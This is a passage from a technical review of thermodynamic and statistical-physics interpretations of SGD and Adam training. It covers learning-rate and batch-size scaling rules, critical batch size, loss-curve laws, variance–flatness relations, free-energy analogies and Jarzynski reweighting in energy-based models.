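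The assumption of Gaussian noise mattered little. Full-batch gradient descent reached 75.5% test accuracy, SGD with batches of 125 reached 89.4%, and full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance as SGD's reached 89.3%. But Li and colleagues also constructed an example in which the linear rule holds at every batch size although the SDE is always wrong, so evidence for the rule does not by itself show that the SDE is accurate.

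### A noise scale or a temperature?

Even where the SDE works, it is doubtful that η/B is a temperature in the full sense. Raising a real temperature helps a system cross energy barriers. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tested six training controls for this effect in small, controlled experiments, including the learning rate, the batch size and dropout (randomly switching off units), and none qualified as an equilibrium temperature. A higher learning rate made the dynamics faster overall, but gave no net help in crossing barriers once this speedup was corrected for. The strength of SGD's noise also differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks stuck on a plateau and networks that had formed the structure being studied, so the covariance was far from constant. According to the paper, one can define nonequilibrium effective temperatures for SGD, but they do not predict escape rates.

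η/B can still be a useful control variable. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, mapped how small networks with two hidden layers train as they varied η/B and the spread of the initial weights. Networks with a wide initial spread jammed and did not learn. At high η/B, fluctuations prevented learning. Elsewhere the networks learned well. Park and colleagues call η/B a temperature but treat training as a nonequilibrium process, and they keep discrete steps instead of passing to an SDE.

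### Adam and the square-root rule

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each gradient component. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, showed that this rescaling changes how η should scale with B. Suppose a gradient component has mean g and much larger noise of standard deviation σ. Adam divides the component by about σ, so after k steps the weight has moved by about kηg/σ on average, with variance kη². Quadrupling the batch halves σ. To keep the same mean and variance over the same number of examples, we must double η and take a quarter as many steps. So η should grow as √B, and η/√B plays the role of temperature. If the noise does not dominate, no SDE approximation exists.

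The complete rule also increases 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ in proportion to B. These set how fast Adam forgets old gradients and old squared gradients, so its running averages cover the same number of examples at any batch size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points between batches of 256 and 8,192. In larger tests, results for small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 points on images and 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on text. The rule works, but less precisely than the linear rule did for SGD on ImageNet.

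Smith and colleagues had also reported matching curves for Adam when they raised B fivefold instead of cutting η fivefold. Under the square-root rule, they should have needed to raise B 25-fold. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was perhaps not sensitive enough to distinguish the rules.

Results for language models vary more. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tuned Adam for a model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Under the square-root rule, the learning rate would increase 32-fold over this range, but an increase of about threefold worked better. Keeping the memory for squared gradients at a fixed number of tokens (word pieces), as in the rule of Malladi and colleagues, did work well. The memory for gradients needed no adjustment, since β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*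 (2026), the best learning rate grew as B^0.558 between 256,000 and 2 million tokens per batch, close to the square-root rule, though this exponent comes from only four batch sizes.

### The critical batch size

These rules can hold only while noise dominates the gradient. To second order, one SGD step lowers the loss on average by

η|∇L|² − (η²/2)[∇L·H∇L + Tr(HΣ)/B]

where H is the curvature matrix. The best learning rate is therefore η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = Tr(HΣ)/(∇L·H∇L). Well below B_noise, the best rate grows in proportion to B, as the linear rule requires. Above it the rate levels off, so extra examples no longer save many steps. The batch size at which this happens is the critical batch size. For Adam, according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), revised theory has the best learning rate fall once B exceeds the noise scale.

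The critical batch size grows with the length of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used an empirical law from Hanlin Zhang and others that puts it at 22.91·D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. This gives about 1.2 million tokens for the hypersphere experiments, which trained on 10.4 billion. The best loss in those experiments varied by less than 0.001 up to a batch of 1 million tokens and by less than 0.004 at 2 million, which fits the estimate reasonably well.

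*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the trade between η and B in language-model pretraining. Wherever a standard schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by √2 and doubles the batch. The paper models Adam as SGD with a normalized step length. When noise dominates, doubling the batch makes the gradient √2 times shorter, so normalization lengthens the effective step by √2. Dividing η by √2 cancels this, so the effective step stays constant while the noise falls, as in the original experiment of Smith and colleagues.

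They trained models on 20 tokens per parameter and compared Seesaw with a cosine schedule at a fixed batch size.

| Parameters | Initial batch (tokens) | Relation to critical size | Cosine loss | Seesaw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 256,000 | At | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
| 300 million | 512,000 | At | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 600 million | 1 million | At | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |
| 150 million | 1 million | Above | 3.1214 | 3.1318 |

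Up to the critical batch size, Seesaw matched the cosine schedule with about 36% fewer sequential steps. The theory predicts this saving because the step count falls to the area under the normalized cosine curve, which is 2/π of the original number. Above the critical size, Seesaw fell behind, and the gap widened as the batch grew. A more aggressive schedule that keeps η fixed and quadruples the batch doubles the effective step each time. Schedules of this kind underperformed, as the theory predicted.

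*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) proposes a different use of the idea, doubling the batch size as the critical batch size grows during training and multiplying η by √2 at each doubling. Meterez and colleagues predict that this will eventually make training unstable, because the effective step keeps growing. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) instead assumes that noise increases as the weights move away from their starting point, and enlarges the batch to limit that noise. This gave a lower validation loss than small or large fixed batches for the same number of tokens. Ordinary cooling should also give some gain, so the result does not establish that growing noise explains the improvement.

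### A river at the bottom of a valley

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, used the learning rate as a temperature to explain how the loss of a language model responds to its schedule. They start from the idea that the loss landscape resembles a river valley. In a few steep directions the weights bounce between the hillsides, and in the many flat ones they drift slowly downstream. Their model has one weight of each kind:

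ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + a(y)x²/2

Here c(y) is the height of the riverbed and a(y) is the curvature of the valley. Because x settles much faster than y moves, we can hold y fixed and treat x as a single weight in a quadratic well. If ηa is small, the stationary variance of x is about ησ²/(2a), where σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient. Multiplying by a/2 gives an average excess loss of about ησ²/4.

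The curvature a cancels because a steeper valley confines x more tightly but raises the loss more for the same displacement. Physicists know this as the equipartition theorem, by which every spring in a body at temperature T has the same average energy, however stiff it is. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves each weight by ±η. Its excess loss is √(π/32)·ση per direction, which is also proportional to η and independent of a.

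The cancellation requires small steps and equal noise in every direction. If steeper directions are also noisier, they contribute more of the excess loss. When ηa is large, the true variance is higher than the approximation ησ²/(2a).

Suppose now that the learning rate suddenly drops from η_A to η_B. The excess loss relaxes exponentially towards its new level:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_B + (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)·exp(−2aη_B t)

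A hot object on a cold surface cools in the same way. The final temperature doesn't depend on curvature, but the rate of cooling does, so steep directions settle first. Lowering the learning rate reduces the final temperature but slows the approach to it.

The fastest way to cool the valley follows from the update of the variance V, which becomes (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ² after one step. Minimizing this over η gives η = aV/(a²V + σ²), and with this choice 1/V grows by the constant amount a²/σ² at every step. The learning rate then follows

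η(t) ≈ (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη)

which eventually falls as 1/t. The schedule starts with a sudden halving. Staying at η leaves the variance unchanged, and so does setting the learning rate to zero. Because the next variance is quadratic in the learning rate, the best value lies halfway between. In a simulation with 10,000 weights of equal curvature, the best starting fraction and half-time agreed with the formula. When the curvatures differed, no single t_h suited them all, and the flatter directions kept more of their excess loss.

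### The test on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps with Adam. The learning rate warmed up over 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000, and fell along a cosine curve to a chosen final value over the last 1,000. For larger final values, the validation loss was close to

3.145 + 110·η_final

so that ending at 0.0001 instead of 0.0006 lowered the loss by about 0.055. The straight line is what equipartition predicts. It also fits a common observation about schedules of this type, that the final decay lowers the loss by about the same amount however long the stable phase lasted.

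They estimated the number of steep directions in the landscape from the slope. Dividing the slope of 110 by the slope predicted per direction, using a measured σ of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, gives about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters. This estimate calls for caution because it assumes that Adam behaves like sign descent without momentum and that all steep directions are equally noisy, and they did not check it by counting steep directions in the curvature matrix. The theory also predicts that the slope falls as 1/√B, but all their runs used the same batch size B.

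The straight line fails at small final learning rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate falling too fast for the valley to stay in equilibrium. Their model allows for this, since too small a learning rate slows the cooling, but they did not fit the rising part of the curve.

They also examined whether changes in the valley's width affect movement along the river. If the valley narrows downstream, the bouncing of x pushes y back towards the wider part with an average force of −a′(y)⟨x²⟩/2. This entropic force, as physicists call it, grows with η, so a high learning rate could in principle stop the weights from moving downstream. To test for this, they trained at stable rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and brought every run to the same final rate of 0.0006. Plotted against the sum of all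 learning rates so far, the losses nearly coincided, with slightly lower values at smaller rates. The force therefore seems weak, at least early in the training of a small model. Consistent with this, raising the stable rate lowered the final loss until the 16-bit arithmetic broke down at 0.0015.

### Predicting whole loss curves

These results suggest that the final loss depends mainly on the sum of the learning rates, which sets how far the weights have moved along the valley, and on the final rate, which sets the valley's temperature. Liu and colleagues found that this holds for GPT-2 if the decay phase lasts at least 3,000 steps. With a shorter decay, predicting the loss also requires knowing how much cooling remains.

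The multi-power law, an empirical formula that Kairong Luo and others published in 2025, includes this delay. It starts with a power law in the summed learning rate and subtracts a term for each cut in the rate so far. A cut from η₁ to η₂ eventually lowers the loss in proportion to η₁ − η₂. The fraction of that reduction that has occurred so far is 1 − (1 + CS)^(−β), where S is the learning rate summed since the cut, rescaled by a power of the new rate.

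Apart from that rescaling, the river-valley model can account for the form of each term. In one valley direction, the share still to come is exp(−2aS). If the curvatures a of the directions follow a gamma distribution, the average of these exponentials is exactly (1 + CS)^(−β). So a wide spread of curvatures would turn the exponential cooling of a single direction into the power law seen in practice.

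After fitting the formula to a few schedules, Luo and others accurately predicted the loss curves of language models under schedules with other shapes and lengths. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The result resembled a schedule with a warm-up, a stable phase and a decay, and it beat the cosine schedule in training. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit, because they had not fitted the formula to the schedule it led them to.

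*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a loss-curve formula for kernel regression, in which a model learns a weighted sum of fixed features. The formula's predictions closely matched the average of 1,000 SGD runs under a cosine schedule, a cyclic schedule, and a constant learning rate with a final decay. But the loss here is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the match does not show that the derivation applies to transformers.

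Neither success shows that the learning rate is a temperature. The multi-power law requires only that each cut in the learning rate produce a delayed, proportional drop in loss, and noise that is uneven across directions could also produce that. The formula does not include batch size, so it does not predict whether a larger batch would cause the same drop.

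## Weight fluctuations and the flatness of the loss

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that weights trained with SGD varied most in the directions where the loss was steepest. If SGD had a single temperature T, they would vary most where the loss was flattest. A weight in a well of curvature a would have an equilibrium variance of T/a and a response to a steady push of 1/a, so the directions that fluctuated most would also respond most. Given the measured pattern, ranking directions by their fluctuations would put the least responsive ones first.

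### The inverse variance–flatness relation

Feng and Tu trained a small MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, using batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1. Once the loss had almost stopped falling, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for ten passes through the data, about 12,000 steps. They then used principal component analysis to find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction, because moving that way widens the gap between right and wrong outputs and keeps lowering the loss. They wandered at random along the others, and about 35 of these directions accounted for 90% of the remaining variance.

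To measure flatness, Feng and Tu moved the weights away from a solution along one direction at a time. The flatness F is the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e (about 2.72) times its value L₀ at the solution. The logarithm of the loss was close to a parabola, which gives a curvature of a = 8L₀/F². In equilibrium, the variance of the weights along a direction should therefore grow as F², but it fell roughly as F⁻⁴ for several learning rates and batch sizes. Doubling the curvature should have halved the variance, but the variance was about four times as large. The inverse relation also appeared with momentum and Adam, on CIFAR-10, and in small convolutional networks.

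They used the result to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3 with a penalty on movement along 200 principal directions of the first task. The penalty was stronger in directions where the loss was steeper. The network learned the new digits and kept the old ones. This suggests that the high-variance directions matter to the task, but the experiment does not test the fourth power.

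### Noise that follows the curvature

Uneven gradient noise is an obvious possible explanation for Feng and Tu's result. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that the small-step variance formula for a single weight, V ≈ ηs²/(2a), also holds separately for each direction that the curvature matrix and the noise covariance share, with s² now the noise variance in that direction. If s² is the same in every direction, flat directions have the larger variance, as in equilibrium. If s² is proportional to a, as many researchers assume, the curvature cancels and all directions have the same variance. This removes the equilibrium pattern but does not reverse it, which would take noise variance that grows faster than the curvature. If s² scales as a^γ, V scales as a^(γ−1), and Feng and Tu's result would require γ = 3.

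The usual argument for proportionality assumes that the network's predicted probabilities match the true ones, which makes the covariance of single-example gradients equal to the curvature matrix. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that each training example has one fixed label. An exact match would then require a probability of 1 for every correct label, which a standard classifier reaches only with infinite weights. They derive a different rule, in which the noise scales with the average squared curvature of the single-example losses, while a is their average curvature. If the single-example losses curve upwards, the average squared curvature is at least the square of the average curvature and at most the maximum curvature times the average, so γ should lie between 1 and 2.

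In single fully connected layers, they measured a γ near 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the examples with the highest curvature also align best with the network's steepest directions. When they gave every example the same leading curvature, γ fell towards 1. Cross-entropy noise can therefore produce a real but weak reversal. V grows at most as about a^0.4 in these measurements, and would grow only in proportion to a even if γ were 2.

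Feng and Tu's own theory also fails to reproduce the observed F⁻⁴ scaling of the variance. They model the loss on each mini-batch as a well with its own minimum and obtain a variance that falls as F⁻², a discrepancy they attribute to their approximations. They also neglect the pull of the well on the weights, arguing that the weights take a long time to relax. This approximation describes weights that have not yet settled, so the variance it gives reflects how fast the weights are moving rather than how far they would eventually go.

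### Short windows, shuffled data and principal components

At learning rate η, a curvature of a takes about 1/(ηa) steps to noticeably constrain a weight (fewer with momentum). Over a shorter window, the weight performs a free random walk, and its variance is proportional to the noise times the length of the window. If the noise is proportional to curvature, steep directions then show more variance than flat ones, even if their stationary variances are equal. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) proves that once SGD has reached its stationary distribution, minima flatter than a parabola can produce larger fluctuations, as intuition suggests.

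Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a reversal that does not depend on the window. Most training code shuffles the examples and uses each one once per pass. If the weights barely move during a pass, the deviations of the mini-batch gradients from the full gradient add up to zero over that pass. A deviation in one direction therefore makes later deviations in the opposite direction slightly more likely, and with M batches per pass, the correlation between any two deviations in the same pass is −1/(M − 1). In a steep direction, a deviation's effect on the weight decays before most of this compensation arrives, whereas in a flat direction the effect lasts long enough for later deviations to largely cancel it.

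For a quadratic loss with momentum m, they calculated a crossover at the curvature 3(1 − m)/(ηM). If noise is proportional to curvature, the variance is the same in all directions above the crossover and proportional to the curvature below it. They tested this on a convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with M = 1,000, m = 0.9 and η = 0.0007, which puts the crossover at about 0.43. Only about 35 directions lay above it. In the rest of the 5,000 steepest directions, after they subtracted the steady drift of the weights, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08. When they drew examples with replacement, the variances stayed equal down to much lower curvatures. The variances still fell in the flattest directions because the window was only 20,000 steps long.

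Principal component analysis exaggerates the effect because, from a finite record, it picks out whichever directions happened to vary most. To match the scale of Feng and Tu's experiment, Kühn and Rosenow simulated 12,000 steps of SGD on a bowl-shaped loss with 2,500 dimensions and the same curvature and noise in each. The variances were equal along the original axes but very unequal along the principal components. In the first layer of the real network, the variance grew as a^1.02 along the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and as a^1.54 along the principal components.

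| Case | Variance as a power of curvature | As a power of flatness F |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal equilibrium | −1 | 2 |
| Noise proportional to curvature | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy noise with γ = 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Shuffled data, below the crossover | 1 | −2 |
| The same, along principal components (one layer) | 1.54 | −3.1 |
| Feng and Tu's measurement | 2 | −4 |

These effects could combine. Shuffling together with γ = 1.4 should give an exponent of 1.4, and if principal components add another 0.5, the total is close to the exponent of 2 that Feng and Tu measured. Exponents from different networks need not add up, but known effects may well account for most of the measured slope.

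Shuffling cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, trained on the full batch so that dropout was the only source of noise. They still found the inverse relation in a residual network and a transformer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, report it throughout dropout training. The 2021 experiments also used principal components, over 3,000 samples, so the problems of basis and window remain. Some of the samples were gradients at frozen weights, which can show that dropout noise follows the curvature but can't show how far the weights move.

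The pattern rules out a single temperature for all directions, whatever its exact slope. Define a direction's effective temperature as its variance times its curvature. A direction with ten times the curvature of another is then ten times as hot if their variances are equal, and a thousand times as hot if the variances follow Feng and Tu's exponent.

### Coupling between layers

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024) derives an inverse relation between weight variance and flatness that requires neither shuffling nor a short window. It studies linear networks with fewer weights than training examples, trained on random data with noisy labels. In a one-layer network, the weights fluctuate more in some directions than in others, but the loss is effectively equally steep along all of them, so there is no inverse relation. The relation appears in two-layer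 networks and requires the coupling between the layers.

A network with two weights, u and v, and output uvx shows how coupling can do this. The loss depends only on the product uv, so the gradient is vG for u and uG for v, where G is the same number in both. Let u = 2 and v = 1/2. Each kick then moves v four times as far as u, so v has 16 times the variance. The curvature is proportional to u² along v and to v² along u, so it is also 16 times larger along v. Variance is therefore exactly proportional to curvature when each layer is considered separately. But when both layers are considered together, the weights fluctuate only along one steep direction, and not along the valley where uv stays constant. The result therefore depends on which weights are included, and Feng and Tu included only one layer.

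### A different energy, and circulating currents

*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that the weights do follow a Boltzmann distribution near a minimum, but with an energy other than the loss. The curvature matrix of this energy is proportional to the inverse of the weights' covariance. This resolves the paradox only formally, because any Gaussian distribution is a Boltzmann distribution for some quadratic energy, and an energy defined from the weights' covariance cannot predict that covariance.

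They inferred the curvature of the loss from the variance and the noise, assuming that the weights had settled. At η = 0.1, the variance along the i-th principal component fell as i^−2.5 and the noise as i^−1.3, so the inferred curvature rose as i^1.2. The weights would then vary more along flat directions than along steep ones, with a stronger dependence on curvature than in equilibrium, and the noise would also be larger along flat directions. The conclusion about the noise conflicts with the direct measurements of Zhang, Yang and Tu, so the weights had probably not settled. Xiong and colleagues suggest instead that Feng and Tu's flatness reflects the loss rather far from the minimum, or that the continuous-time approximation fails.

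Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, had already proved a more general result, that SGD minimizes the average of a certain potential plus an entropy term. This potential matches the training loss only if the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction). The noise in deep networks is far from isotropic, with the rank of the gradient covariance as low as 1% of its dimension. They conclude that the most likely paths run in cycles instead of jittering around a minimum, so detailed balance fails.

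Uneven noise causes such currents in a quadratic well only if the curvature matrix H and the noise covariance C do not commute (HC ≠ CH). If they share the same axes, each direction acts like a separate weight with its own temperature, and no probability circulates. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and Tu found an average correlation of about 0.07 between the noise in different curvature directions, compared with about 0.2 after rotating the noise at random. The axes are therefore close but not identical. The remaining correlations involve the steepest directions, and the normalized difference between HC and CH can exceed its value for randomly rotated noise, so currents may be substantial despite the near alignment. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that the circulating part of the dynamics looked small, but rescaling the weights to make the noise isotropic enlarged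 it by several orders of magnitude.

### Flat minima and generalization

Feng and Tu interpret the strong noise in steep directions as a form of annealing that drives the network out of sharp minima and lets it settle in flat ones, which many researchers expect to generalize better. This interpretation requires two steps beyond the inverse relation. The first is to go from comparing directions around one solution to comparing different solutions, and the second is to show that flat solutions generalize better.

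There is decent theoretical support for the claim that SGD prefers flat minima. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* derives an exponential preference for them from curvature-dependent noise. Wu, Wang and Su, in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, use stability instead: for squared error and networks that fit every example, they prove that SGD can stay only at minima whose curvature lies below a bound. A single weight illustrates the reason. If example p has loss aₚw²/2, each step multiplies w by 1 minus η times the average curvature in the batch. Let a be the mean of aₚ and ca² its variance. The fluctuations stay bounded only if

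a ≤ 2/(η(1 + c/B))

so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch rules out sharper minima.

The preference for flat solutions has exceptions. According to *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD minimizes the fluctuation of the gradient, not the curvature. For squared error, each output contributes to this fluctuation by roughly its curvature times the variance of its error. If two outputs have error variances of 1 and 0.01, removing one unit of curvature from the noisy output reduces the total fluctuation even if it adds 50 units to the quiet one, so SGD can end up in a sharp solution.

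The link from flatness to generalization is weaker. Zhang, Zhou and Xu found that dropout led to flatter minima and raised the test accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-100 from 34.1% to 54.7%, but dropout changes more than flatness. Laurent Dinh and others also pointed out in 2017 that one can change the curvature without changing what the network computes. In the two-weight network, the weights u = v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input, and hence the same test error, but the curvature along the steepest direction, proportional to u² + v², is about 50 times higher in the second case. Raw flatness therefore cannot determine generalization, and a bound on curvature may restrict how SGD represents a function more than which function it learns.

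Measures that adjust for the scale of the weights avoid this objection, but they have not predicted generalization reliably. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and others tested several of these measures on image and language models, many of them transformers. Sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with test performance, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data.

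Flatness may still be useful when combined with the weights' fluctuations. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) starts by bounding the generalization gap using the information the final weights carry about the training set. Adding hypothetical noise to the weights reduces that information, and in flat directions it raises the loss only slightly. How much this improves the bound depends on how well the flat directions line up with the directions in which the final weights vary. Feng and Tu found that weights varied mostly in steep directions, which would be poor alignment. However, they measured variation during one run, which may not resemble variation between runs on different training sets.

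## Free energy, gas laws and entropy production applied to training

No single temperature describes the weight fluctuations in every direction. A thermodynamic law could still hold for aggregate quantities such as the average loss and the overall spread of the weights, and several groups have looked for one.

### Does SGD minimize a free energy?

A body held at temperature T settles into the state that minimizes its free energy F = U − TS, where U is its average energy and S is its entropy, a measure of how widely its states spread. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) proposed that SGD at a fixed learning rate also settles into a state that minimizes a free energy, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weight distribution, and T rises with the learning rate.

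They trained two sizes of a scale-invariant convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at a range of learning rates, keeping the weight vector at length 1 throughout. The smaller network, with 8 channels, was underparameterized and could not fit every training image. The larger one had 64 channels and many more parameters than training images, so it was overparameterized.

An accurate estimate of entropy requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights D, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues used a rougher method. They took N = 1,000 points from a window of the training path, linked each point to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the links to get Λ. The estimate is S = D log Λ − (D − 1) log N, up to an unknown constant that cancels when one compares entropies at different learning rates.

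For each learning rate, they then chose a T that made U − TS lower at that rate than at any other. This T is in effect the slope dU/dS. The choice minimizes the free energy by construction, so the fit could fail only if no suitable T existed or if T did not rise with the learning rate. Neither happened in the small network once they had excluded the lowest rates, at which training had not settled, and the highest, at which the weights wandered almost at random. The large network behaved in the same way at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates it converged towards a minimum, and dU/dS, now measured along the training run, fell towards zero. Earlier work had already established that a network that fits every example can settle at the minimum, because there is no gradient noise there.

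The test is weak, because a suitable T exists whenever the plot of U against S rises and curves upwards. A system with no common temperature can pass it. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl with two directions, and uneven noise gives them temperatures of 1 and 3, so the average loss is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Raising the learning rate by 1% raises U by 0.02 and S by 0.01, so the fitted temperature is 2, and it grows in proportion to the learning rate as the hypothesis requires. Yet this distribution does not minimize U − 2S, which would require both directions to be at temperature 2. The test doesn't detect this because it compares the distribution only with those at other learning rates. Passing it therefore shows little more than that higher learning rates leave the loss higher and the weights more spread out.

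*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) derives a free energy for whole basins of the loss. The formula depends on the assumption that the noise covariance matches the matrix that rescales the gradient. This match guarantees a Boltzmann distribution.

### Weight decay as pressure

A balance between noise and weight decay sets the length of scale-invariant weights. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...* that this balance has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT.

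| Gas | Training at learning rate η |
|---|---|
| Pressure p | Weight decay λ |
| Volume V | r²/2, where r is the length of the weight vector |
| Temperature T | ησ²/(2r²), where σ² is the noise variance per direction at r = 1 |
| Gas constant R | (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of weights |

The noise variance in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the weights is σ²/r², so the balance is λr² = (η/2)(d − 1)σ²/r². Halving both sides gives the gas law, λ · r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 · ησ²/(2r²). Sadrtdinov and colleagues find it striking that the law holds even though weights, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas, interact strongly. It holds because the interactions enter through the loss, whose gradient is perpendicular to the weights and so drops out of the balance.

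They proposed four tests, and all four succeeded in a three-dimensional simulation with isotropic noise. In real networks, the noise is uneven and an unknown potential replaces the loss as the energy, so they could run only two of the tests. They trained a slimmed-down ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each setting. The length r grew as the fourth root of η/λ, as predicted, except when η and λ were both large. They call this result a sanity check because it can be derived without thermodynamics.

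The other test was a Maxwell relation, which links the ways in which entropy responds to two controls:

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2

After a quadratic fit smoothed the noisy entropy estimates, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. This was a new numerical prediction, but one can also derive it without thermodynamics. Multiplying η by c and dividing λ by c leaves the product ηλ unchanged, and in rotational equilibrium that product sets how the direction of the weights moves. Only the length of the weights changes, by a factor of √c, which adds (d − 1)/2 · log c to the entropy. This argument works for any distribution of directions, with or without detailed balance. It also explains why the relation held even though σ², which the theory takes to be constant, varied in the experiments, mainly with ηλ.

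That variation matters more for the temperature. At λ = 0.1, the measured T fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest a real gas as a better model and hope Maxwell relations will help design learning-rate schedules that control how fast entropy falls.

### Temperatures for single layers

Other papers give each layer its own temperature, but their definitions are incompatible. *Partial local entropy and anisotropy in deep weight spaces* (2020) uses the variance of the layer's average gradient, but reports that the noise is uneven even within a layer and remains so long after the test error has stabilized. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2023) uses the time-averaged kinetic energy of the weights and compares it with η/(2B), where B is the batch size. *On the Temperature of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) uses the squared distance between a layer's output and its "ideal"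 output, which one can obtain from the trained network or by working backwards from the labels.

These numbers describe the noise in the gradients, the motion of the weights and the size of the errors, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In physics a temperature also predicts which way heat flows between two bodies in contact, and a layer temperature would be more convincing if it predicted something comparable between layers.

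### The Jarzynski equality

Fluctuation theorems apply to systems that an outside agent drives away from equilibrium. Start with a system in equilibrium at temperature T and change its energy function at any speed. The work W that this takes varies from one repetition to the next. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski proved that

⟨exp(−W/T)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/T)

where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the equilibrium states before and after the change.

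A single coordinate x with energy x²/2 at T = 1 has variance 1. Suddenly making the well four times as steep takes work 2x² − x²/2 = 1.5x², which averages 1.5. The free energy rises by ½ log 4 ≈ 0.69. Averaging exp(−1.5x²) over the initial Gaussian gives 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5, which equals exp(−½ log 4), as the Jarzynski equality requires. The sudden change wastes 0.81 units of work on average, whereas a very slow one would waste almost none.

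Gavin Crooks found a more detailed relation: the probability of doing work W, divided by the probability of getting it back when the change runs in reverse, is exp((W − ΔF)/T). *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (2022) tested this on a simulated decision-maker that used a Metropolis–Hastings type of algorithm, then applied it to people adapting their movements. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, describes the human experiment as the first test of these theorems outside physics. The simulation's agreement with the relation is unsurprising, since such algorithms have detailed balance built in. SGD lacks detailed balance and its stationary distribution is usually unknown, so we cannot compute the W and ΔF needed to apply the theorems.

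### Reweighting samples in energy-based models

The Jarzynski equality is most useful for models that are defined by a Boltzmann distribution. An energy-based model assigns every possible image x an energy U(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−U(x)), so the fluctuating quantities are the images rather than the network's weights. Training requires averages over the model's distribution, which changes with every update. A standard method, persistent contrastive divergence, estimates these averages from a set of sample images and moves each image slightly after every update, but the samples lag behind the model's distribution.

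*Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality* (Carbone, Hua and colleagues, 2023) corrects the lag by giving each sample a weight based on the work done on it so far. In the example above, the average of x² is still 1 just after the well steepens, but its equilibrium value is 0.25. Weighting each sample by exp(−1.5x²) gives exactly 0.25. With unlimited samples, the correction is exact even for finite step sizes.

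However, a few samples can end up with most of the weight. The effective number of samples falls to 66% of the actual number in the one-coordinate example, and to about a billionth with 50 such coordinates. The model must therefore change gradually, and when the weights become too uneven, the algorithm copies the heavy samples and drops the light ones.

Carbone and colleagues tested their method on two well-separated clusters in 50 dimensions. All the methods found the clusters, but only theirs learned the clusters' relative sizes. On MNIST images of the digits 2, 3 and 6 in the ratio 4:2:1, it also recovered the proportions better than persistent contrastive divergence. On CIFAR-10 it improved the Fréchet inception distance, an image-quality score for which lower is better, from 36.4 for the best baseline to 30.2. Training took 36 hours instead of 34.

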